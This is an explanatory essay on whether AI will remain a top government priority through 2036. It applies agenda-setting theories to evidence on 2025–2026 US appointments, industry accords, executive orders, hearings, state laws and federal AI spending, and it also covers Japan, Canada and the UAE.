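# Whether AI will remain a top government priority over the next ten years

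## What a top-tier priority is, and how issues rise and fall in government

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that people normally do by thinking, such as writing, programming, recognising images and planning. In late 2026 it ranks near the top of the government agenda in Washington and several other capitals. Whether it will still rank there in 2036 depends partly on the technology and partly on how governments divide their time, because a president or prime minister can deal with only a few matters in person, and other issues always compete for that time.

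Forecasting whether AI will remain a top priority is most useful to people who must make commitments years ahead. A student who begins a doctorate on AI policy in 2027 will be looking for a senior post in the mid-2030s. A donor who endows an institute has to guess whether officials will still want its advice by then. People who draft laws have to make a similar guess, because a statute that leaves the hard choices to an agency's yearly judgement works only as long as somebody powerful cares what the agency decides. Fixed duties written into the law depend much less on such interest.

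### Priority, attention, salience, spending and direction

All governments face more complex problems than they have the attention and resources to address, so only some problems reach the agenda (Signé, 2026, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*), and fewer reach the top of it. A top-tier priority is one of the few issues that a head of government handles personally and that gets senior staff, money and action across ministries.

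An outsider can check most of this. For a top-tier priority, the president or prime minister chairs the meetings and announces the decisions, rather than a junior minister. The official in charge reports straight to the head of government and can shift money and give instructions to the defence, energy and education departments, rather than only send them letters. An issue that fails these tests is not top-tier, though it may still be important and have many people working on it.

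Attention is the time and notice that officials, legislators or the public give an issue, whatever they decide about it. It is easier to give than priority. Hughes (2015), in *The Politics of Partisan Issue Attention*, points out that a speech on the floor of the House of Representatives takes a member almost no effort, whereas a bill, a hearing or a recorded vote takes work and is therefore a better sign that policy may change. Salience is how important voters consider an issue compared with others. In the United States, the usual measure is a Gallup question that asks people to name the country's most important problem. An issue can be a top priority with hardly any salience. For example, presidents do not delegate the command of nuclear weapons, though few voters think about it day to day.

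Spending is also different from political attention. Budgets often grow through inertia, as when more people qualify for a benefit, so Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, rejected budget changes as a measure of attention. Finally, direction is what a government wants to do about AI, such as promote or restrict it. A president who personally revokes the previous administration's AI rules changes direction, but also shows that AI is worth a president's time.

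Commentators easily confuse how strictly a government regulates AI with how high a priority AI is. Just before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group predicted in GZERO Media's *5 AI trends to watch in 2025* that Trump would "care less" about AI. The remark came in a passage on regulation, so it could have meant lighter rules or less presidential time. If it meant less presidential time, it was wrong, because AI became a higher priority in Washington over the next two years.

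When AI was mostly treated as one part of the technology contest with China, Joel Predd of the research organisation RAND asked in comments to GZERO Media whether it would become a topmost security issue in its own right. The same distinction matters if AI falls in priority, because officials may lose interest in it or may stay interested but handle it as part of something else. In August 2025 the political scientist Matt Grossmann said on the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* that AI policy was turning into energy, health, education, foreign and economic development policy all at once. This happened to computers long ago, and no head of government now treats them as an issue, even though every ministry runs on them.

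### AI's rise on government agendas

Governments wrote their first national AI strategies in 2016 and 2017. The Obama White House published a research plan in October 2016, Canada funded a national strategy in March 2017, and China's State Council issued a development plan that July. Trump signed an order creating the American AI Initiative in 2019, and the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021. Science advisers and industry ministries did most of this work. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff 2024) counted 1,477 messages about AI that members of Congress posted on Twitter from 2017 to 2019, fewer than ten a week in total. *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas et al. 2019) calculated that the members of one Congress a few years earlier sent about 900 tweets a day on all subjects. Its list of 46 political issues that those members discussed in 2013 and 2014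 includes Ebola, student debt and the Keystone XL pipeline, but not AI.

AI became a higher priority for governments after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year Joe Biden had signed a long executive order on AI, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had hosted an international summit on AI safety. The change of president in 2025 altered the direction of American AI policy far more than its priority. Trump picked a White House "AI czar", David Sacks, before taking office, and that summer Congress argued over whether to stop the states from regulating AI. By late 2026 heads of government in several capitals were handling AI themselves. AI took ten years to rise this far and has been near the top for only the last few, which is too short a record to extrapolate from. But political scientists have spent half a century studying how other issues rise and fall, and three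 of their accounts are directly relevant to AI.

### Downs: why the public gets bored

The American economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known explanation of why issues fade. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that public attention in the United States rarely stays on one domestic issue for long, even when the problem is very important and still unsolved. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

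In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than after the public takes an interest, as Downs thought was true of racism, poverty and malnutrition in America. The next stage is alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967 in Downs's example, make people suddenly aware of the problem. They are alarmed but also confident that society can fix it fairly soon, and politicians feel pressure to share that confidence.

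Then people realise that significant progress would take more than money, because much of the problem stems from arrangements that millions of people enjoy. Car traffic, for example, pollutes the air but also gets drivers where they want to go. Intense public interest then begins a gradual, almost imperceptible decline. Some people lose heart, some find the subject threatening and stop thinking about it, and others get bored. By then, the public is usually discovering a newer issue with alarm. The older issue enters a long post-problem stage, in which interest is low but occasionally revives. Average attention stays higher than before the public discovered the issue, because most of the agencies and programmes that politicians founded during the period of enthusiasm carry on.

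Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these tend to share three characteristics: a minority, usually under 15 per cent of the population, suffers much more from the problem than most people do; the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority; and the problem is not intrinsically exciting, or no longer is. For example, interest in the causes of the riots faded once the riots were no longer on the nightly news.

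AI fits these conditions unevenly. Its effects reach office workers, schoolchildren, voters and anyone who shares an electricity grid with data centres. Downs expected the environment to hold attention longer than most issues for a similarly broad reason, that pollution threatens almost everybody. But if most people get a useful tool and a mild worry while a minority lose their livelihoods, AI comes closer to the pattern of a fading issue. However, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi suggested to Grossmann that job losses among professionals could force the subject onto the agenda sooner than factory closures did, because professionals have more money and political influence.

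AI closely fits Downs's description of who benefits from a problem. The companies that build AI, their investors and a great many users gain from the arrangements that cause the harm, so any serious restriction takes something away from some of them. AI does not fit his description on excitement, because new models and new incidents arrive every month and the technology changes much faster than poverty or smog did. This novelty protects AI from losing public attention only while it continues, so a plateau, meaning a period in which AI capabilities improve much more slowly than before, would remove that protection.

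So Downs's account gives reason to expect public interest in AI to decline, though later than usual. It doesn't give a date, because Downs never said how long any stage takes. The account is also less applicable to AI because Downs wrote about domestic problems, whereas governments both fear AI and value it as a source of growth and military strength. And the cycle describes the public's interest, but the people in charge decide what is a top-tier priority.

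### Kingdon: why timing matters

John Kingdon wanted to know why, before any decision is made, some subjects become prominent on government agendas while others do not, and which solutions officials seriously consider. His 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, draws on 247 interviews conducted from 1976 to 1979, according to SuperSummary's guide to the book.

Kingdon describes three streams that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they should act on, often because a statistic worsens or a disaster strikes. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and lobbies work out proposals, mostly without knowing when anyone will want them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, election results and changes of personnel. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready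 proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, so that action becomes possible. Somebody usually has to join the three streams, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. Most windows close unused because the event passes, the sympathetic minister moves on, or nobody has a workable plan. A window can also close because officials have acted and feel they have dealt with the matter.

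Because of that last possibility, a big AI law might not keep AI a top priority. Passing a major statute is a sign that the issue ranks high at the time, but it also gives a busy head of government a respectable reason to turn to something else.

Kingdon's framework suggests that AI will have several openings for government action, with quieter periods between them. The problem stream will probably continue as long as incidents do. The policy stream already includes licensing schemes, audits, export controls and research programmes. Politics is the least predictable of the three streams. New presidential terms begin in January 2029 and January 2033, and each brings in people who may have built their careers on other issues. The economy also matters. Parinandi, who studied state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, told Grossmann that states were less likely to adopt AI policy when inflation or unemployment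 rose. Parinandi attributed this to legislators not wanting to be blamed for policies that voters might connect with lost jobs. This finding concerns the adoption of state laws in an early period, so it applies to presidential priorities only by analogy.

Kingdon's framework is better at explaining why something happened than at forecasting it. It does not provide the odds that a policy window will open in a given year. For a ten-year question, it is mainly useful for showing that AI's importance alone does not guarantee that it will remain a top priority.

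### Baumgartner and Jones: long calm, sudden shifts

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that most areas of policy barely move for long periods and then change abruptly, a pattern that a theory of smooth decline misses. They attribute the stability to a "policy monopoly", in which a small circle of officials, firms and specialists runs the subject. Cairney (2011) explains in *Understanding Public Policy* that the monopoly holds together around one dominant image of the problem. American nuclear power was Baumgartner and Jones's leading example. While nearly everyone saw it as cheap energy and progress, a friendly agency and congressional committee governed it with almost no interference. After critics linked it to danger, other committees, courts and state governments claimed a say, and the monopoly collapsed within a few years.

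The shifts are abrupt because attention is scarce. Jones and Baumgartner, quoted by Hughes, later called attention "a bottleneck through which all matters must squeeze". Leaders cannot adjust every policy a little each year as the facts change, so they neglect most subjects until pressure builds, then make large changes all at once.

Baumgartner and Jones also gave more weight to the agencies that survive a burst of public attention, which Downs had treated as a feature of the twilight stage. They argue that these agencies are the main result, because enthusiasm creates institutions that shape policy for decades after the public has lost interest.

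Peters and Hogwood had already tested the point by coding 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982, recording whether each one founded, abolished or replaced a body. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The 1970s, which in their tables run to mid-1982, had 54 per cent of the changes in energy and 67 per cent of those in the environment. After the peak, activity fell but did not return to its old level. In defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport, it was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before. After a body was founded, the usual next step was to replace it. In commerce, replacements rose from 38 per cent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s.

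The figure of 66 per cent should be treated with caution. For areas that peaked in the 1940s, the "before" period has less than seven years of data. Housing, which also peaked in the 1940s, had 16 changes in the 1930s and then 13, 20 and 16 in the decades after the peak, which is little or no rise. A bureau can also be reorganised and still be neglected. Downs's own example of a survivor, the Office of Economic Opportunity, shows how much influence an institution can lose. Congress replaced it in 1975 and closed its successor in 1981, though its preschool programme, Head Start, outlived both.

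This work suggests that AI offices, laws and research programmes have good prospects of surviving to 2036 in some form, but that their survival would be weak evidence that AI is still a top priority. A stable group of regulators, defence officials and companies could run AI policy competently for years without the president's involvement. If AI falls from the top tier, it may fall quickly, and a new shock could return it just as fast. Peters and Hogwood found that government reorganisation peaked at the same time as public concern or immediately after it. New AI offices are therefore partly a lagging indicator, and a wave of them could be expected near the peak of attention as well as during its rise.

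### Whether legislators follow the public

In all three accounts, the public plays some part in the rise and fall of issues. Monthly polls cannot show how large a part, because legislators and voters both change focus within days, so Barberá and colleagues used Twitter to get a daily record. They collected 651,116 messages from members of Congress in 2013 and 2014, along with tweets from about 25,000 randomly chosen American users, 10,000 people who followed major news outlets, 10,000 supporters of each party and 36 media organisations. Software sorted the words into 100 topics, from which the researchers drew their 46 political issues. They fitted a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which each group's attention to an issue on a given day depends on its own attention and the other groups' attention over the previous seven days.

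Legislators followed shifts in attention more than they led them, and they responded most to their own party's supporters. If Democratic supporters gave an issue 10 percentage points more of their attention for a single day, the model predicted that Democrats in Congress would give it about 3 points more in total over the next 15 days, and about 7 points more if the supporters' shift was permanent. When the general public made the same shifts, the predicted increases were 2 points (one-day) and 4.5 points (permanent) for Democrats in Congress, and 1.5 and 3 points for Republicans. The difference between supporters and the general public is larger in practice, because the general public talks about politics so little that its attention hardly ever shifts by 10 points. Influence in the other direction was weaker, and a one-day shift by members of Congress moved Republican supporters by only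 0.75 to 1.25 points. Media coverage also strongly predicted what legislators discussed next.

The study measures what people talk about, so it can show which group shifted first but not that one group caused the other to shift. Barberá and colleagues also note that members of Congress are more likely to make large shifts because they discuss politics far more than anyone else in the sample. Still, the result suggests that broad, mild public concern about AI would do little to hold Congress's attention, and that committed supporters of one party who kept raising the subject would do more. They might also shift the attention of both parties. Hughes analysed more than 43,000 short House speeches from 1989 to 2012 and found that the majority party responded when the minority party shifted its focus.

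Schiff applied similar methods to AI, using the 1,477 congressional tweets from 2017 to 2019, about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to sort the messages into three framings: economic (innovation and growth), geopolitical (competition with China) and ethical (bias, rights, safety). The table shows the change in Congress's weekly tweets associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the public's. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if no link existed.

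| Framing | Congress's weekly average | Extra tweets | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 6.66 | 1.49 | +22.4% | 0.003 |
| Economic | 2.28 | 0.46 | +20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethical | 1.98 | 0.26 | +13.1% | 0.149 |
| Geopolitical | 0.81 | 0.03 | +3.7% | 0.733 |

Greater public interest in AI was associated with greater interest in Congress, both overall and in discussions of the economy. The link for ethics could be due to chance, and there was almost no link for geopolitics. A rise in congressional tweeting about AI was associated with an increase of only 2.4 per cent in the public's. A second model, which included delayed effects and the newspaper, produced similar results, with public attention accounting for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

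This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that Congress takes little notice of the general public, because the two samples differ. People who tweeted #AI before ChatGPT were enthusiasts and professionals, much closer to an attentive minority than to a cross-section of voters. The increase in congressional tweets is also tiny, only one or two a week, and Schiff warns that outside events could have moved both groups at once.

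Over those three years, ethical framings rose from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, while among the public they rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Geopolitical framings rose from about zero to a quarter of Congress's AI tweets, with no sign that the public was leading. Schiff suggests that on military and geopolitical questions legislators may have been listening only to experts. Attention of that kind can start without voters and may continue without them, although the evidence here is limited to 187 tweets.

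## What appointments, offices and laws show about AI's rank

Appointing someone to run AI policy is a bigger commitment for a politician than a tweet or a floor speech, because it takes up a senior person's time and gives that person a reason to keep raising the subject. But governments also hand out titles to look busy, so the details of an appointment matter more than whether one was made.

### How to read an appointment

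Seniority matters because AI policy involves many ministries. A Treasury secretary or an intelligence chief can usually get other departments to cooperate, but a junior minister often can't. However, a senior official who takes on AI in addition to a full-time post may have very little time for it. A dedicated AI minister may have the time but little authority.

A direct reporting line to the head of government matters only if the official and the leader actually meet, which an organisation chart doesn't show. Staff and budget determine what the official can do between meetings. The legal basis determines how hard the post is to abolish. An American president can revoke a predecessor's executive order alone, but repealing a statute requires a vote of both houses of Congress. Until a new leader inherits the post, nobody can tell whether AI is a priority of the government or only of the leader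 who created the post.

A leading indicator changes before a shift in priority, and a lagging one changes only after it. When a leader loses interest, the first signs are probably that deputies take over meetings, missed deadlines draw no complaint and vacancies stay open. Staff numbers and statutes change much later, if at all. The gradings in the table are judgements and don't come from a statistical test.

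| What to check | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence | Indicator | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seniority | Cabinet-level official | Junior minister or outside adviser | Leading | Fairly easy, since a leader can borrow a famous name |
| Other duties | AI is the main job | AI is one job among several | Leading | Hard |
| Reporting line | Frequent meetings with the leader | A line on a chart | Leading | Easy on paper, hard in practice |
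| Staff and money | Own staff and budget | Borrowed staff | Lagging | Hard |
| Legal basis | Statute | Announcement, charter or executive order | Lagging | Hard |
| Change of leader | A successor keeps and uses the post | Only the founder has used it | Lagging | Impossible in advance |

Priority lists and mentions in speeches take little effort to produce, so they are weak evidence of AI's rank. On the White House website, the menu above The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) puts "Lead the World in AI" first among nine top priorities. The same menu puts "Reform Government (DOGE)" fourth, although Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, had told Reuters in November 2025 that DOGE, the cost-cutting office Elon Musk once led, no longer existed as a central body. A leader's mention of AI can be equally weak evidence. Kraus (2025),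 in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that the term first appeared in the documents of the G7, a club of seven rich democracies, in a 1982 address by the French president François Mitterrand, and then effectively disappeared until 2016.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a federal AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in a social media post on 4 October 2026. Riley (2026) gave the fullest account of its members in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Kupor; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also serve. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David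 Sacks, the previous AI czar, advise from outside government. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Few American task forces could rank higher in seniority and reporting line. Sacks was a venture capitalist working as a special government employee, a status that federal law limits to 130 days a year. Clayton is Senate-confirmed and has a set of agencies to call on. The link to Wiles may matter as much as the link to Trump, since a chief of staff has a large say in what reaches the president.

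The Force is weaker on time, because its chair and vice chairs all have other full-time jobs and its work has an end date. Kupor, for example, runs human resources for the whole federal government. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The report is therefore due in mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers to assess AI risk in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. Under the charter, members must also plan for AI-enabled threats while preventing "overregulation". Clayton said the recommendations on security breaches would rely on powers that agencies already hold, so at least this part of the work doesn't depend on Congress.

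Whether the Force continues after it reports will be better evidence of AI's rank than its launch was. In an interview with Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, Kupor hinted that the government might divide AI regulation among different agencies. If that happens, AI could stop being an issue the president handles directly and become part of other policy areas, as computers did.

Curi also described rival camps inside the Force. Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worried that new rules or a slowdown would reduce competition. The dispute is about the direction of policy, but it is also mild evidence that AI is a priority, because cabinet members seldom fight over subjects they consider minor.

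The White House remained active on AI while the post of AI czar was vacant in 2026. An empty post is normally a bad sign, but it does not always mean that a government is losing interest. Sacks gave up the job in March, and Trump did not name a successor until October. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that the law firm King & Spalding called the second Trump administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance up to then. It set up a voluntary system through which developers give the government access to advanced models before release. According to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the order also told agencies to speed up the use of AI in cybersecurity and to prioritise cases against criminals who use AI. By October, according to Curi, the Commerce Department had managed reviews of top models from Anthropic,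 OpenAI and Google.

### The accord, its deadlines and the new name

Five days before he announced the Force, Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies at a White House lunch and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. A president who negotiates with an industry in person and publicizes who attended is treating its product as a top-tier priority.

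The accord is one page of text and one page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into computer systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and a committee of independent board members receives reports from all three.

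These promises had no dates in September. On 3 December officials from the Force met the six companies and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. No deadline applies to the auditors' work. Minimum internal standards for the controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies have promised only to "aim" for a board committee meeting by the same date, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

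The follow-up is better evidence of AI's priority than the strictness of the terms. Officials returned to the subject nine weeks after the ceremony, with deadlines soon enough for outsiders to check whether they are met. Stan lists the three vice chairs and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as attending the December meeting, but not Trump. Such delegation is normal at this stage. If much more junior officials were running the meetings by 2028 and nobody had noticed a missed deadline, that would be one of the earlier signs that AI was losing priority.

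On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump also called on Congress to write the new term into law, and that he increasingly regards American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. The order suggests strong personal interest, but it is almost worthless as evidence of AI's priority in 2036, because changing a name takes little effort and a successor from either party might drop the term to avoid using Trump's vocabulary.

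### How easily a later president could undo all this

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it on that basis. It creates no new regulatory requirements and no penalties for breaking its promises, according to CCTV News' *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster. The Force has no statutory basis either, so a new president could end it by not calling another meeting.

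The record of similar pledges is discouraging. In February 2024 leading AI companies signed the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference, promising to limit the harm AI might do to elections. Kraus found that the pledge expired at the end of that year and that nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it. The Biden White House had obtained broader promises in July 2023 from seven companies, which Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to internal and external security testing, partly by independent experts. According to *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the administration also announced that it was preparing an executive order and intended to pursue bipartisan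 legislation. The order followed that October and lasted less than fifteen months, and Congress never passed a broad law on AI safety.

The 2026 version could last longer, partly because the accord leaves open the option of turning its steps into "laws and regulations" over time. Kupor and other officials also argue that audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law. On this argument, a company that tells investors its AI controls work, after its own auditor has told the board they don't, could be sued whoever is president. The argument is plausible but untested, and it depends on companies making public claims definite enough for investors to rely on.

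More importantly, an agreement can be fragile even when its subject remains a priority. At Munich in 2025, the elections pledge lapsed, but AI remained "a major issue", in the words of one participant quoted by Kraus. In Washington, four of the seven companies from July 2023 returned to the White House about three years later, under a president of the other party, and again promised outside checks on their models. A future president could revive these promises as quickly as another could drop them. Because the promises are so easy to undo, there is good reason not to rely on the accord for safety, but much less reason to expect AI to lose its rank.

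### The 2025 repeal of Biden's order

A government can sharply change the direction of its AI policy without making AI less of a priority, as Trump did in his first week back in office. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required developers of advanced models to report to the government, called for guidance on watermarking AI-generated content, and started work on privacy, civil rights and jobs. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. A forecaster who counted repeals as losses of priority would have wrongly lowered AI's rank.

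Three days later Trump signed a new order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes the three orders that came with it, on the political neutrality of language models that agencies buy, faster approval of data centres, and AI exports. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists two more orders before the end of the year. The November order launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI, and the December order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

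The effect of a repeal on AI's rank depends on what the government does next. AI would have fallen down the agenda if Trump had revoked Biden's order and then done nothing, but he replaced a cautious policy with an ambitious one and kept signing orders. The offices mostly survived too. Kraus describes how Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The American institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with the new task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This fits Peters and Hogwood's finding that governments tend to replace an organisation rather than close it without a successor.

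Policy then moved partway back toward Biden's approach. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state outlet, noted that Biden's order had required companies to share safety test results with the government, and by June 2026 Trump was asking companies to voluntarily give officials access to their models. But this is only one change of president, and it came while AI was improving quickly and public interest was growing, so it is no guide to what a new president would do with an inherited AI policy during a plateau.

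### AI ministers and headquarters in other countries

Japan has the firmest legal basis of the cases here. In May 2025, under Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, parliament passed a law to promote AI. It requires the government to draw up a basic plan and creates an AI Strategy Headquarters chaired by the prime minister. Sanae Takaichi automatically became chair when she took over as prime minister in October, and the cabinet adopted the first basic plan in December. The headquarters has therefore already survived a change of leader, although both leaders came from the same party. The Super Intelligence Force will face its first change of leader by January 2029 at the latest.

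However, a legal duty to chair a body does not guarantee that a prime minister will spend much time on it. Japanese law also puts the prime minister at the head of headquarters for space and for ocean policy, and few people would call the oceans a top priority in Tokyo. The AI law makes it likely that Japan will still have an AI headquarters in 2036, but it does not settle how involved the prime minister will be.

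In May 2025 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made Evan Solomon the country's first minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation. Solomon sat in cabinet with AI as the main part of the job, which is not true of anyone leading the American Force. But Solomon also took charge of a regional development agency for southern Ontario, and relied on the existing industry department for staff. A Canadian prime minister can create or merge such a portfolio in a reshuffle without a new law. If a later cabinet has an industry minister who handles AI among other things, that would be a modest sign that AI had become less of a priority, and outsiders could easily spot it.

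The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister of state for AI, Omar Al Olama, in October 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The title was mostly a statement of intent at first. The country has since become one of the most eager state investors in AI, so the appointment was an early sign of a real commitment. But it would have been hard to tell from the appointment alone whether the money would follow.

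### What counts of hearings, rules and laws measure

Appointments are few and each needs interpretation, so it helps to look at numbers as well. The AI Index counted 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. AI-related federal regulations rose from 1 in 2016 to 58 in 2025, and new state AI laws rose from fewer than 10 in 2020 to 150 in 2025.

The number of witnesses before Congress fell by 22 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while activity elsewhere increased. Both were the first year of a new Congress, so the election calendar does not explain the drop. But it may not mean that Congress was losing interest, because a long government shutdown kept the House away from Washington for much of autumn 2025, and the count also depends on how many people each committee invites.

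Witness numbers can also fall while rules accumulate because legislators hold hearings partly to learn. In 2023 many of them were new to AI and called experts to explain it. Once members know the basics, the work moves to drafting, negotiation and agencies, which don't require witnesses. A count of AI hearings may also miss hearings on banking or hospitals in which AI takes up half the questions. Between the Congress of 2017–18 and the one that began in 2025, industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 to 37 per cent, while academia's fell from 26 to 15 per cent. That change fits a shift from learning about AI to deciding what to do about it, but heavier lobbying would produce the same pattern.

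The number of regulations is a poor measure of how strictly the government controls AI. The Executive Office of the President accounted for 28 of the 58 in 2025, so nearly half came from the president's own staff rather than from agencies writing detailed rules. One of the AI Index's examples is a rule on exports of advanced chips and AI models, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. The total is a better measure of presidential attention than it may seem, because repeals also take up the president's time.

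State laws mostly reflect the priorities of the states. California passed 20 of the 150, and Missouri and Rhode Island have never passed one. States have been active partly because Congress has not passed a comprehensive law, so their total could keep rising even as federal interest declines. A count also gives every law the same weight. Colorado's 2024 act on discrimination by algorithms was among the first of its kind, but in 2025 legislators pushed its main compliance dates back to mid-2026.

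The AI Index counts a state law only if the final text contains the words "artificial intelligence". This makes the count consistent but too low, since some laws on deepfakes or automated decisions don't use the phrase. The same method would now be very unreliable at the federal level, because if agencies follow the renaming order, the phrase will appear far less often in their documents from late 2026, even if they write about AI as much as before.

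The three series end in 2025, before the Force, the accord and the June order. The fairest comparison for the 2026 hearing figures will be 2024, because both are election years, when members of Congress spend much of their time campaigning. For federal documents, researchers will have to search for both names.

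## What budgets and long-term plans show

Spending is better evidence of a government's priorities than titles, hearings and executive orders, which cost little, because a dollar spent on AI can't go to cancer research or shipyards. The inertia that led Peters and Hogwood to distrust budgets is also weaker for AI than for pensions, since nobody qualifies for AI money automatically and Congress has to renew most of it every year. The larger problem is that people use the word "budget" for sums at very different stages, from a president's request to money already spent.

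### From announcement to spending

In the United States, the process usually starts with an announcement, which may come without funding. Trump's Genesis Mission for AI in science, which drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project, had no defined budget when it launched in November 2025, according to Kovac (2026) in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

A president's budget request to Congress is better evidence of priority than an announcement, because the White House has to fit the sum into a total and rank it against what other departments want. But a president loses little by asking for too much. The Federation of American Scientists' *DOE's FY27 Budget Request* cautions that the Energy Department's request is "just that, a budget request", and that Congress will probably have its own ideas.

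An appropriation, the law that lets an agency spend, is stronger evidence than a budget request because majorities in both houses have agreed to give up other uses of the money. An authorisation permits a programme and names an amount but provides no money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill, which the House Science committee approved unanimously, that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 for the federal AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whereas Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026.

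The agency then obligates the money, making a legally binding promise to pay, by signing a contract or awarding a grant. Appropriated money can remain unobligated for a long time, because of delay or because officials dislike the programme. Kovac reports that at a hearing in July 2026, House members asked Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in held-up grants at the National Science Foundation (NSF). Spending is the last step, when the Treasury pays contractors and universities as they do the work.

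Each step from budget request to payment is stronger evidence than the one before, because more people have committed themselves and fewer can still back out. But each step also reflects older decisions. A request reflects what the president wanted this spring, whereas a payment may reflect what an earlier Congress wanted three years ago. Requests are therefore the better early sign that AI is falling in rank, and obligations are the better check on whether a past commitment was real.

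### American public spending from 2020 to 2024

The best public series on federal AI spending comes from Stanford HAI, which searched federal records for contracts, grants and "other transaction agreements" (flexible deals outside the normal purchasing rules) and added up the obligations made after AI work first appeared in each award. Its chart gives running totals, so the obligations for a single year are that year's total minus the previous year's. For 2021, that is $5.72 billion minus $3.28 billion, or $2.44 billion.

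| Year | Running total since 2013 ($bn) | Spending in the year ($bn) | Increase on the year before ($bn) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.28 | 1.24 | 0.43 | 53% |
| 2021 | 5.72 | 2.44 | 1.20 | 97% |
| 2022 | 9.72 | 4.00 | 1.56 | 64% |
| 2023 | 14.59 | 4.87 | 0.87 | 22% |
| 2024 | 20.44 | 5.85 | 0.98 | 20% |

Spending rose every year, but much more slowly after 2022. The annual increase fell from $1.56 billion in 2022 to less than $1 billion in each of the next two years. Percentage growth fell even more sharply because the base was larger.

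The timing of spending growth makes it hard to infer AI's priority from this series. Spending grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, when AI was mostly a matter for science advisers, and slowed just as presidents and prime ministers took it up. A forecaster using only this series in 2024 would have concluded that AI was losing momentum in Washington. But budgets lag behind attention, so a surge could still appear in the figures for 2025 and later.

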